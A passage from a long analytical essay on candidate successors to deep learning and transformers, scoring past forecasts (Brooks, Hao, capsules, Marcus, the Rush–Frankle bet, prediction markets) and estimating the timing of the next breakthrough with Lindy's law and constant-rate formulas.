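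If most of the field adopts hybrids, they could narrowly count as a new standard recipe. Developers swap one kind of layer for another and keep the rest of the network, much as they did with residual connections. A pure state-space model that made attention unnecessary would have a stronger claim to the middle level, but that looks less likely. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that even exponentially more linear-attention layers, which are closely related to state-space layers, add little to what a few full attention layers can do.

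### Text diffusion, Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and world models

A text diffusion model starts with every token in a passage hidden and fills in many at once over several rounds, instead of writing one token at a time. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, matched Llama 3 of the same size and beat GPT-4o on reversal tasks, such as recalling the line of a poem that comes before a given one. LLaDA and Llama 3 had different training data, so the comparison between them is not controlled. Speed may matter more than accuracy. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion produced 1,479 tokens per second.

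Dubach says hybrids with state-space layers are already in production, but lists diffusion only as a possible future component. If most developers switched to diffusion, the change in training objective and in the order in which models generate text would be enough to make it a new standard recipe. It wouldn't displace the transformer, because LLaDA, a diffusion model, is itself a transformer.

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks make a more basic change, giving every connection its own adjustable curve in place of a single weight. The units only add up the results. The inventors claimed in 2024 that small networks of this kind were more accurate than ordinary networks on mathematical and scientific problems. Runpeng Yu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore soon compared the two with equal numbers of weights and operations. The ordinary networks generally did better, except at representing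 symbolic formulas.

No later controlled result seems to have reversed that finding at the scale of a language model, and no leading model is known to use these networks. They could still help scientists who want to extract a formula from a trained network. Inside a transformer they would replace the dense layers, which makes them a refinement.

LeCun's world-model programme has the bigger aim of getting machines to learn a model of how the world behaves, mostly from video, and then plan by trying out actions in that model. His architecture, JEPA, turns the visible and hidden parts of a scene into vectors and learns to predict the hidden part's vector from the visible part's. Because it doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

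The best-known result is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on under 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories that had supplied none of its data. This is impressive for so little robot data, but it isn't a comparison with a language model at equal compute, which would be hard to design because the tasks differ so much. World models of this type are still mainly a research programme, with no evident role in the leading chatbots.

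LeCun's programme still uses deep learning, since V-JEPA 2 consists of transformers that learn by backpropagation. He presents it as an alternative to language models, which many people take to mean an alternative to deep learning. If the programme succeeded as he hopes, its data source and training signal would be new, a change at the same level as pretraining. None of these candidates, as currently built, would be a new learning principle.

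### Wins that vanish and advantages that grow

Most tests of new architectures use small models, because large ones are expensive. This can mislead in both directions.

A small model may gain from a trick that a large one doesn't need, and TRM is a possible example. *Mela* (2026) notes that giving TRM more layers had led to overfitting instead of better scores. In the HRM-Text experiments, looped transformers generally beat ordinary ones of the same size, but less consistently when the ordinary transformer was larger and used the same compute. Hinton's capsule networks, an earlier would-be successor, also started with good results on small images. Gwern wrote in mid-2023 that none of the many proposed variants had replaced the standard transformer "in more than a few niches".

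The opposite mistake is to drop a method whose advantage grows with compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew this way, so someone who tested the transformer only at very small sizes might have seen hardly any benefit.

Measuring at several budgets helps with both problems. Suppose two methods have these compute-equivalent gains over a tuned transformer, where a value below 1 means the method is worse. The numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that each trend continues.

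| Method | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP | Projected at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |

Method A beats method B in every test so far, including the largest. But A's gain shrinks by about a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute, while B's grows by about a quarter. If these trends continue, B will overtake A at a little under 10²¹ FLOP. The projection covers four orders of magnitude, so a small error in either slope could reverse the result. It would justify a larger test of B but fall far short of showing that B is a breakthrough.

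Hybrids have some evidence of this kind. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) fits curves of training error against compute, and the hybrids beat full attention throughout. Using seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer did well at high budgets, and the developers chose that ratio for their larger model and four to one for the smaller. Merrill and colleagues also found that their hybrid used data more efficiently than transformers in smaller, fully controlled experiments. HRM-Text has no comparable curve, which is the most important gap in the evidence for it.

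### Chips and software built for transformers

Supporters of a rival can object that these tests aren't fair. Chip designers and programmers have spent years making transformers fast, and a new method has to compete on the same equipment. Dubach thinks the transformer beat recurrent networks because it ran well in parallel on GPUs, and that any successor will have to do the same. Gwern notes that programmers have optimised the plain transformer so heavily that it can handle much longer texts than before, which removed part of the reason for replacing it.

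Mamba shows that the handicap is real. When a state-space model like Mamba writes text, the chip spends most of its time moving the state in and out of memory, while much of its arithmetic hardware sits idle. An operation count therefore understates how long the model takes to run. Lahoti and colleagues redesigned the update to do up to four times as much arithmetic per step in about the same time, and accuracy improved. HRM-Text has a similar but less fundamental problem. Its attention pattern needs special handling in the standard programs for running language models, particularly in multi-turn conversations.

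But the objection can also excuse any failure, since a supporter can always say that the right chip doesn't exist yet. One way to limit this is to report two comparisons, one at equal numbers of operations and one at equal time or cost. If a new method does better at equal operations but worse at equal time, the hardware may well be holding it back. If it does worse on both, there must be another explanation, most likely that people know much less about how to tune it.

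A method can also succeed on unsuitable hardware. AlexNet did so on chips made for video games. Olmo Hybrid ran slightly faster than Olmo 3 in early training tests, on hardware that supposedly favoured Olmo 3. Its speed was partly due to Gated DeltaNet's inventors having arranged the calculation to suit GPUs, which may not be possible for methods that can't be written as large matrix multiplications. The hardware objection is strongest for those methods, and a poor result on today's chips is better evidence about whether laboratories will adopt them soon than about whether the idea is good.

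## How past forecasts of a breakthrough have fared

Several forecasters gave dates for deep learning's successor, and those dates have now arrived or are close. Few of them said exactly what would count as a successor, and some described their forecast differently once they knew the outcome. It is fairest to judge each forecast by its original wording and to score it twice, once as a prediction of a new standard recipe and once as a prediction of a new learning principle. A prediction of a mere refinement could hardly fail, because refinements appear every year.

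### Rodney Brooks's next big thing

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, published a table of dated predictions on his blog. He expected the "emergence of the generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning" between 2023 and 2027. He added that someone was already working on it, that papers about it had already come out, and that before 2023 people would make many claims to have found it, all of them wrong.

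A commenter whom Brooks addressed as Yann replied that the general idea of deep learning, using gradients to tune stacks of adjustable blocks, was "simply not going away", and that he would have written "supervised learning" wherever Brooks wrote "deep learning". Brooks answered that he hadn't meant deep learning would disappear. He expected the hype around it to burst and a new "poster child" to take over, which applicants to the top graduate schools would mention more often. That made the prediction much easier to fulfil, because it only required a change of fashion.

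Four years later, Brooks seemed to want more than a change in what was popular. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) wrote that people were excited about transformers, unsupervised learning, and foundation models, which are large trained models that developers adapt to particular applications. All three looked to him like derivatives of deep learning. He wrote that he would be "terribly disappointed" if nothing else came along, and would probably have to give himself "a bad grade".

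ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in January 2024 Brooks said his prediction had come true. In a passage quoted in New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs* (2024), he says it was clear by March 2023 that large language models were the next big thing. He adds that the key paper, on the transformer, had appeared in 2017. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) agreed that the prediction had come true. On the forum Hacker News, sashank_1509 (2025) called the claim "clearly false", arguing that a language model is deep learning scaled up and a reasoning model is just a language model trained to reason.

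The objection is right about the words "beyond deep learning", and Brooks's remarks in 2022 support it. He thought then that transformers and foundation models were candidates that would earn him a bad grade, and the main change over the following year was that many more people had heard of them. But he had explained in 2018, before he knew the outcome, that he meant a new centre of attention. He was right on that reading, and the event was a new standard recipe. His forecast has not yet come true as a prediction of a new learning principle, and it has a little over a year left to run.

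The details of the forecast deserve less credit than its main claim. Nearly every method builds on earlier work, so it was safe to say that relevant papers already existed. The comment about premature claims looks wrong, because people were already promoting transformers and foundation models in 2021, and Brooks later accepted that they had chosen correctly. The opening date was close, since ChatGPT appeared a month before 2023 began, but Brooks (2026) admits in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that he was lucky there. He also says he had no idea that the next big thing would be language models.

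In his latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), Brooks grades seven more predictions and says that none dated before 2030 is left. The next big thing isn't among the seven, so he had evidently settled it earlier, and the review adds no new argument about it. He is stricter about self-driving taxis. He says Waymo only appears to have delivered them, because the original promise was that cars would drive themselves, and people step in remotely to help Waymo's cars. If he applied "beyond deep learning" as strictly, language models would not qualify.

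Brooks has since predicted that academics will try out "neuralish" systems that go well beyond the simple threshold units developed by 1960, which he says underlie recent successes. He expects several candidates but no clear winner by 2036. This implies that he doesn't regard language models as a change that deep either.

### MIT Technology Review's word count

Brooks also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories saying the era of deep learning was over. He marked this as fulfilled in January 2021, citing The Economist, but *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019) was a better example from two years earlier. It reported MIT Technology Review's analysis of every abstract in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, an online archive of papers, up to 18 November 2018.

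The magazine counted words in three ways:

- It measured how often individual words appeared per thousand words of text. Among the hundred most common, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" had declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" had grown most.
- It worked out what percentage of papers mentioned each of five methods, including neural networks, Bayesian networks and support vector machines. Neural networks took off in the early 2010s.
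- It compared mentions of reinforcement learning with mentions of machine learning of any type. Reinforcement learning had risen quickly in the last few years.

As with any word count, a paper that mentions neural networks only to say that it avoids them still counts as a mention. Hao also warned that this section of the archive goes back only to 1993 and holds a fraction of the field's work. (Vision, language and machine learning have sections of their own, where a lot of deep learning papers go.)

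A bigger problem is that the forecast came from a pattern described by Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, and not from the counts. Neural networks led in the late 1950s and the 1960s, symbolic methods in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. Domingos said the pattern should continue in the 2020s. None of the three trends in the counts was a decline in deep learning, and the rise of reinforcement learning wasn't evidence of one, since AlphaGo, the Go program that Hao credits with that rise, used deep networks.

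The magazine's data fit this pattern badly. Hao writes that the learning methods competed steadily through the 1990s and 2000s, with no single winner in either decade. The largest shift in the data, away from knowledge-based systems, was complete only by the early 2000s, whereas under the pattern their dominance ended around 1990. Six periods of dominance would also be a small sample, even if the dates were right.

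Domingos was less pessimistic about deep learning than the article suggested. In August of the same year, Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* reported that he expected deep learning to keep producing advances by itself for another 20 years. Frank Chen of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had guessed 40. These forecasts also have years left to run, but they have been much more accurate so far.

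The wording has changed too. In a copy that the blog Climateer Invest posted on the day of publication, the subheading says the era of deep learning "is coming to an end". Robitzki's *The Era of Deep Learning Is Coming to an End*, written for Futurism, repeated this stronger version. By January 2022 the wording on the magazine's page was "may come to an end", which no outcome could prove wrong.

The forecast in the original subheading has failed so far, since deep learning dominates the field more now than it did nearly eight years ago. The weaker version, that some other technique will reign in the 2020s, could still come true by the end of 2029. Hao was comparing deep learning with methods like support vector machines, so the shift from the deep learning of the 2010s to large-scale pretraining doesn't fulfil the forecast. The magazine now expects more continuity. According to TechTarget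 (2026), it suggests in its list of what matters in AI this year that language models may be followed by more language models, which it calls "LLMs+".

### Hinton's capsule networks

Some forecasts named the method that was expected to replace the current one. In 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton proposed a replacement for the ordinary convolutional network in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*. Hinton had long disliked pooling, the step that keeps the strongest response in each neighbourhood and discards its exact position. A network that pools can detect a nose and a mouth without checking that they are in the right places to make a face.

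A capsule is a small group of units whose output is a vector. The vector's length stands for the probability that some object or part is present, and its direction for properties such as position and angle. Capsules in one layer pass information to the next like this:

1. Each lower capsule *i* multiplies its vector *u*ᵢ by a learned matrix *W*ᵢⱼ to predict the vector of each higher capsule *j*. The nose capsule, for instance, predicts where the face should be.
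2. Each higher capsule takes a weighted sum of these predictions and shrinks it to a length below 1.
3. A lower capsule then sends more of its output to the higher capsules that agree with its predictions. If the nose and the mouth predict the same face, both send more to the face capsule. The network repeats the last two steps a few times.

The capsule network had an error rate of 0.25% on MNIST, the set of handwritten digits on which the 2006 network had an error rate of 1.25%. It did much worse on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Seven capsule networks with their outputs averaged misclassified 10.6% of the images, while the best convolutional networks at the time misclassified less than 4%.

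"Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" said there were fundamental reasons to believe that capsules were the better approach, but that it would probably take many more small insights to outperform a technology as highly developed as convolutional networks. It gave no date, so strictly the forecast can't be proved wrong. Outsiders hoped for more, largely because Hinton, a co-author, had been right about neural networks when few others believed in them.

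Those hopes haven't come true. Capsules never became standard in image recognition, where the main new competitor to convolutional networks was the transformer. Hardware may be part of the reason, since two Google engineers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, cited capsules in 2019 as an example of an idea that existing chips and software ran poorly. Hardware doesn't explain the weak results on photographs, which Sabour and colleagues thought were partly due to capsules trying to account for everything in a cluttered background. If capsules had succeeded, they would have been a new standard recipe at most, because the capsule network was still trained with backpropagation.

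### Gary Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, predicted trouble for deep learning but did not expect any particular new network to replace it. In 2019, Axios reported his view that machines without common sense would never understand a passage of fiction or tidy a cluttered home. He wanted developers to build basic knowledge into AI systems, probably by borrowing from symbolic AI, which spells out relationships between things.

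In March 2022, Gary Marcus argued in the Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that deep learning worked best when rough results were enough and mistakes mattered little. He wrote that models had been observed to improve predictably with size, but that this pattern might not continue, and that scaling might already be reaching its limits on truthfulness and reliability. He proposed combining neural networks with symbolic methods. He gave no deadline and no measure of progress.

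Less than a month after the essay appeared, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a striking image generator, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 followed within about a year. If the wall meant that deep learning would stop improving, the essay was wrong. The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index kept rising, and rose faster after 2024 than before.

Marcus has replied that he never claimed this. He says he was writing about specific weaknesses, such as invented facts and unreliable reasoning, and that bigger models still have them. By 2025 he was also arguing that leading models had improved partly by running code, which makes them the kind of hybrid he had recommended.

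The first part of this defence fits the essay's text but not its title, which is what most people remember. The second part has some merit, since reasoning training relies on programs that check answers and was added to scaled-up pretraining. But the checker mostly supplies rewards, and the model that learns from them is still a transformer trained by backpropagation. If any neural network that can run a program counts as a hybrid, the prediction is almost impossible to prove wrong. Marcus was arguably right that scale alone wouldn't be enough, but wrong so far that the rest would have to come from outside deep learning.

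### The Rush and Frankle bet

Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, made opposing forecasts on the narrower question of whether a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle says yes and Rush says no. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces their proposition.

Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, asked Rush why he took that side. Rush had been impressed by S4, an early state-space model, and wanted to believe that a small laboratory could still invent something radically new. He had also given a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years and concluded that nothing important in their core had changed. But he was already saying, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Teams that train very large models have to plan years ahead and avoid risky changes, and chip designers build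 for the dominant architecture, which makes that architecture harder to displace. He said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

The terms specify a date and a subject but don't define "Transformer-like". When Potts asked whether a diffusion model would count as a different architecture, Rush said he would have to talk to Frankle. A Manifold trader who asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models reported that they count as transformers if the experts are. Another trader asked about Jamba, a hybrid of attention and state-space layers, and nobody gave an authoritative answer.

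That gap matters more now that large hybrids exist. The biggest Qwen3.5 model uses full attention in a quarter of its layers, so it counts as a transformer if one such layer is enough, but not if at least half are required. Under another question, Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components" counts as a new architecture, provided the model is also much better in some important way. The same hybrid could therefore count as a transformer in one question and a new architecture in another.

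Forecasters on Manifold and Metaculus have given quite different odds. Manifold's users trade play money, and the price serves as a probability. Metaculus combines individual forecasts without trading. Its version of the question is *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024).

| Site | Date | Chance that transformers still lead | Participants |
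|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2024 | 72% | 13 |
| Metaculus | Between the other two | 90% | 16 |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | 98% | 19 |
| Manifold | August 2025 | 56% | 126 |
| Manifold | April 2026 | 64% | 129 |

These are the latest available odds. They are several months apart, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap, since both sites were moving in the same direction. Some Manifold traders may be allowing for the risk that a hybrid will count against Frankle. The use of play money probably matters too. Someone who trusted the 98% could have bought at 64% in April and expected a profit of about 53% (0.98 / 0.64 − 1), although a large purchase would have pushed the price up. Traders either didn't believe the 98% or didn't care enough to act on it. Nineteen forecasters is also a small group.

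The site with the lower Brier score will have made the better forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If transformers still lead, Manifold's 64% will score 0.13 and Metaculus's 98% will score 0.0004. If they don't, the scores will be 0.41 and 0.96. Metaculus has the lower expected score if the true chance is above 81%, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

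As of October 2026, with less than three months left, the chance looks higher than that. Nearly all the leading models whose design is known still contain transformer layers, and most people would probably call a hybrid "Transformer-like". Rush's best hope is that he and Frankle agree on a narrow definition of that term, and they should do so before anyone knows which model leads on the day.

### The paradigm after reasoning

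Manifold's *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?* shows how much worse the problem gets when the event is vague. In July 2025 the odds were 10% for the first half of 2025, 23% for the second half, 24% for the first half of 2026 and 18% for the second, or 75% in total by the end of 2026. Only three people seem to have traded, and the 10% still on the first half of 2025, which was already over, suggests they weren't following the market closely.

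The question's description calls it "fuzzy". The new paradigm has to be a significant advance and different in some way, so a smarter model or a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) wouldn't count, but a nearly infinite context window or an "autonomous agent API" (an API is an interface through which programmers use a model) would. OpenAI had already released an API for building agents in March 2025. One trader could therefore say that the paradigm had arrived before the question was widely seen, while another could insist on more autonomy and wait for years.

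No later odds or resolution seem to be available. By October 2026 companies were selling far more capable agents, but agents are mostly a way of using models that have already had reasoning training. No new standard recipe has clearly followed reasoning training, and no new learning principle is in sight. The 75% looks too high if the question requires a new recipe or principle, but the event may already have happened if a new kind of product counts.

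### Scoring the forecasts together

The verdicts in this table are for October 2026, so some could still change.

| Forecast | Date | Criteria | Outcome | As a new standard recipe | As a new learning principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsules will prove the better approach | 2017 | None | Not widely adopted | Wrong so far | Not predicted |
| Brooks: next big thing beyond deep learning | January 2018 | General agreement, 2023 to 2027 | Language models, 2023 | Right | Wrong so far |
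| "Yann", replying to Brooks: deep learning isn't going away | January 2018 | None | Still dominant | Compatible with one | Right so far |
| Hao: era of deep learning ending | January 2019 | "Soon", in the 2020s | Still dominant | Right only if reinterpreted | Wrong so far |
| Domingos: 20 more years of advances | August 2019 | Deep learning alone | Advances continue | Compatible with one | Right so far |
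| Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | March 2022 | None | Faster progress, some weaknesses remain | Partly right that scale needed additions | Wrong so far |
| Rush: transformers will lose the lead | 2022 | Most language benchmarks, 1 January 2027 | Undecided | Probably wrong | Not predicted |
| Manifold: new paradigm after reasoning, 75% by end of 2026 | July 2025 | "Fuzzy" | No clear arrival | Probably too high | Not required |

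Forecasts of continuity did better than forecasts of replacement, at least at the highest level. But these forecasts aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. People remember a forecast because it came true, because it failed embarrassingly, or because someone famous made it. Brooks's entry is well known partly because he could claim victory, and Marcus's essay partly because ChatGPT came out eight months later. By contrast, one of the better forecasts of 2018 was a commenter's reply under a blog post, which said that deep learning would stay.

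Selective memory can badly distort a track record. Suppose 50 people each forecast a different breakthrough and five are right. If others remember 80% of the correct forecasts and 10% of the wrong ones, they will remember four successes and four or five failures. The forecasters will seem to have been right nearly half the time, when only 10% were. These numbers are invented, but any similar difference in memory has the same effect. Critics who collect only failures can make the record look worse than it is.

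Brooks avoids some of this by keeping his whole list public and grading it every year. Even a complete list can be hard to interpret, because some predictions are easier to get right than others. Many of his say that something will not happen before a certain date, so they come true if it never happens. In his 2022 review, Brooks asks whether he deserves credit for predicting slow progress on ideas that nobody turned out to be working on.

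### What better criteria would have settled

Most of the disputes in the table are about words, and a sentence or two written in advance would have prevented them.

- **How large a change.** Brooks could have said whether a system trained by backpropagation would count as "beyond deep learning". If so, he was right in 2023. If not, nobody would be arguing about it yet.
- **A deadline.** "Soon" and "hitting a wall" let a forecaster wait indefinitely. Marcus could have named a test of reliability and a score that no pure neural network would reach by 2025.
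- **Borderline cases.** Rush and Frankle could have listed hybrids, mixture-of-experts and diffusion models, and said how many layers need full attention. Any cut-off is a bit arbitrary, but it does less harm if both sides accept it before they know whom it favours.
- **Ties.** Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* resolves to yes if the result is too close to call, because then no architecture has clearly surpassed the transformer. It still left traders asking whether Mamba is a transformer.
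- **Missing information.** A bet about architecture should say whether to leave out models whose developers keep the design secret, and whether it is void if too few remain.

A workable rule for settling the Rush and Frankle bet might be to examine the ten highest-scoring models with published architectures on a named index on 1 January 2027. Frankle would win if at least six of them had full attention in a quarter or more of their layers, and the bet would be void if the index had fewer than ten models with published architectures. Anyone could check the result in an afternoon, but the rule would exclude the best closed models. It would also count a hybrid with attention in one out of five layers for Rush, even if the model couldn't work without those layers.

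Precise criteria can measure the wrong thing. Brooks's remark about graduate applications was his most checkable statement about the next big thing, since a university could count words in the applications. But a rise in applications that mention language models would show what students want to study, not whether anyone had found a new way to build learning systems.

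## Estimating when the next breakthrough might come

Few people who forecast deep learning's successor showed how they arrived at a date. Two simple formulas give the probability of another breakthrough based on the record of past ones, without requiring any idea of what it will be. The estimates here measure time from October 2026.

### Lindy's law

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argued that needing a new paradigm wouldn't necessarily put artificial general intelligence (AGI) a long way off, because a new paradigm could arrive soon. AGI means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Alexander was replying to people who say that language models can never become AGI, and that it must be far off because it would need a new paradigm.

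Alexander describes AI as a family tree. Its main branching points are neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Today's chatbots all share a recent ancestor, and he asks how far back their common ancestor with AGI is. Critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with transformer language models. If they are right, AGI might need a new idea as revolutionary as the transformer, or perhaps as deep learning.

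To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. He gives only the results, but they match a standard formula:

P(wait longer than *s*) = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

The formula follows from assuming that today is a random point in the gap between two breakthroughs. Nine years have passed since the transformer. The next breakthrough is more than three years away only if those nine years are less than three quarters (9/12) of the whole gap. A random point falls in the first three quarters 75% of the time, which leaves a 25% chance of a wait of three years or less. In general, if *t* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the median wait is *t* years and the 25th percentile is *t*/3.

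| Starting point | Years so far | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 (Alexander's date) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Deep learning, 2006 | 20 | 6.7 years | 20 years | 60 years |

Starting from 2006 instead of 2010 adds four years to the median but less than a year and a half to the 25th percentile. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should give it a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years, which is about when believers in language models expect AGI anyway. But he uses only the near end of the range, and the same calculation gives a 25% chance that the next idea as big as the transformer is more than 27 years away, and a 25% chance that the next as big as deep learning is more than 48.

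The rule also uses only one fact about AI, the date of the last breakthrough. A year after the transformer paper, the median wait it gave for the next breakthrough would have been one year. In 2022 its median date was 2027. Now it is 2035, and it will keep moving later until another breakthrough happens.

### A constant rate

The alternative is to assume that breakthroughs arrive at random but at a steady average rate. If there were *n* of them in the 20 years since 2006, the chance of at least one more in the next *s* years is

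1 − e^(−*ns*/20)

For the next five years this comes to 22% if *n* is 1, 39% if it's 2 and 63% if it's 4. Kai-Fu Lee would say one, and Morris would say four. Alexander's list also has four since 2006, though not quite the same ones. Someone who counts only AlexNet and the transformer would say two. The last two columns give the chance of another breakthrough by October 2031:

| What counts | Number since 2006 | Latest | Constant rate | Lindy's law |
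|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning's success in 2012 | 1 | 2012 | 22% | 26% |
| AlexNet and the transformer | 2 | 2017 | 39% | 36% |
| All four of Morris's candidates | 4 | 2024 | 63% | 71% |

Switching from the strictest definition of a breakthrough to the loosest changes the estimate by more than 40 percentage points, while switching formulas changes it by about eight at most. Two people who put the chance at 22% and 63% may therefore agree completely about what has happened in AI and what is likely to happen next, but define a breakthrough differently.

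The formulas differ more over long periods. On the strictest definition, the chance of waiting more than 60 years is 5% at a constant rate and 19% under Lindy's law. Anyone who cares mainly about a very long wait has to choose between them.

Any rate estimated from so few events is also uncertain. With four breakthroughs in 20 years, a standard 90% interval for the underlying rate gives a five-year chance of between 29% and 90%. With one breakthrough, the range is 1% to 69%. The estimate also depends on the starting year. Counting from 2012 would give four breakthroughs in 14 years and a five-year chance of 76%, but starting the count at a breakthrough tends to exaggerate the rate.

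The constant-rate formula doesn't work for new learning principles. There have been none since 2006, so *n* is zero and the formula gives no chance of one ever arriving. One alternative is to treat the rate as unknown, start with every possible rate equally plausible, and then give faster rates less weight because 20 years have passed without an event. Averaging over the reweighted rates gives exactly Lindy's formula with *t* = 20, or a 20% chance within five years. That is probably too high, because the method starts by treating ten new learning principles a year as no less plausible than one a decade.

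### Whether the old rate will continue

In the constant-rate formula, doubling the rate has the same effect as doubling the count. For someone who counts two breakthroughs, the five-year chance of another is 39%. It would rise to 63% if conditions were twice as favourable as before, and fall to 22% if they were half as favourable.

Researchers find the easy ideas first, which is the obvious reason to expect a slowdown. Alexander answers that fields also gain researchers over time, which usually keeps the gap between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained them at an unprecedented pace. He therefore expects a shorter wait than Lindy's law implies, but he gives no figures for these claims. Science as a whole may have become less disruptive, though this is disputed. Such a decline might mean that big ideas are getting harder to find, but it's a poor guide to any one field.

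Extra researchers also help less if they all work on the same thing. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, complained about this in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", he said, and there were now more companies than ideas. He thinks companies like scaling because more data and compute reliably give a better model, while researchers told to find something new may find nothing.

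Sutskever doesn't think a lack of compute is holding back new ideas. AlexNet needed two GPUs, and by his account no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he estimates equal about two of today's. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only as people validated it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. So cheap compute makes it easier to show that an idea works on a small model, but finding the next transformer among 50 candidates may still take expensive experiments, especially if its advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's seems to have done.

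AI may speed up the search for a new paradigm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Stanford audience in 2026 that language models can clearly find new knowledge, because one of OpenAI's models had recently disproved a mathematical conjecture. But according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he also said they "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that need a lot of judgement. Looking for a new paradigm is arguably such a task. Even AI that only ran experiments faster would raise the rate of breakthroughs somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much.

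Alexander's last argument fits badly with his own calculation. He thinks the leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, then renewed progress. But if the laboratories have hardly been looking since 2017, nine years without a replacement is weak evidence about how hard one is to find, and a weak basis for applying Lindy's law. The chance of a breakthrough would then depend mainly on when scaling stops working.

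The premise is only partly true, because researchers inside and outside the big companies have put serious work into state-space models and other rivals. "A few months" also seems optimistic. Laboratories could try many ideas quickly, but having many untested proposals doesn't guarantee that one of them will work.

### From obscure papers to general intelligence

A breakthrough can come years before its main effects. The transformer paper appeared five years before ChatGPT. Alexander expects the next gap to be shorter because most of those five years went into scaling up, and labs now have the computing power. If he is wrong and the new method takes seven years to mature, he would have to change his estimate from a 25% chance of AGI within three to five years to a 25% chance within ten to twelve.

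Yarrow Bouchard had argued that the process would be slow in an Effective Altruism Forum post of 16 October 2025, *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*. Bouchard expected something better than language models to come along at some unknown date. Even if someone discovered it soon, Bouchard thought it "extremely unlikely" to go from conception to working AGI within seven years. If AGI needed as much computing power as some estimates give for the human brain, most researchers with unproven ideas couldn't afford to test them.

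Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also doubts that language models will become AGI, asked readers to imagine someone in 2018 predicting that an approach that amounted to a paper or two would attract hundreds of billions of dollars and 40,000 papers within seven years. This person also predicts that AI, which couldn't then pass a school science test, will be passing doctoral exams in every field. People would have called this absurd, he said, but it happened. A future approach could move even faster because researchers now have more compute and better software.

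Bouchard replied that the example weakens his case. If language models do lead to AGI, seven years had not been enough, and even optimists expected it to take another two to seven, for a total of 9 to 14. If they don't lead to AGI, the example shows only that a lot can happen in seven years, which nobody had denied. Another commenter, titotal, doubted that today's tools would help much, since engineers had built them for the current approach. Byrnes replied that "big data" software predated the deep-learning boom but turned out to be useful for it.

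Byrnes readily accepted that a new approach might take longer than seven years. But he rejected the idea that seven years or less had a very low probability, say under 10%, and suggested starting nearer to 50%. Bouchard conceded that the original claim rested on intuition, and offered slower examples, such as the four decades between backpropagation (which Bouchard dates to 1970) and AlexNet.

Much of the disagreement was about which paper to count from. Byrnes agreed that the *first* obscure paper on an approach usually comes far more than seven years before superhuman AI, but he was counting from the *last* obscure paper, just before the approach becomes impressive enough for everyone to notice. Counted that way, the decades before AlexNet are only weak evidence against his claim. The next paradigm might also already exist in papers that few people have read, in which case some of the wait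 that Lindy's law predicts would be for recognition rather than discovery.

Byrnes seems right that the evidence can't support a very low probability. It doesn't support 50% very well either, because his one example of a seven-year rise didn't, in his view, end in AGI. Some of Bouchard's evidence also looks weaker now, especially the claim that AI agents were terrible and unlikely to improve quickly. That weakens the argument against language models more than the argument about how long their successor would take.

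### Who thinks a new paradigm is necessary

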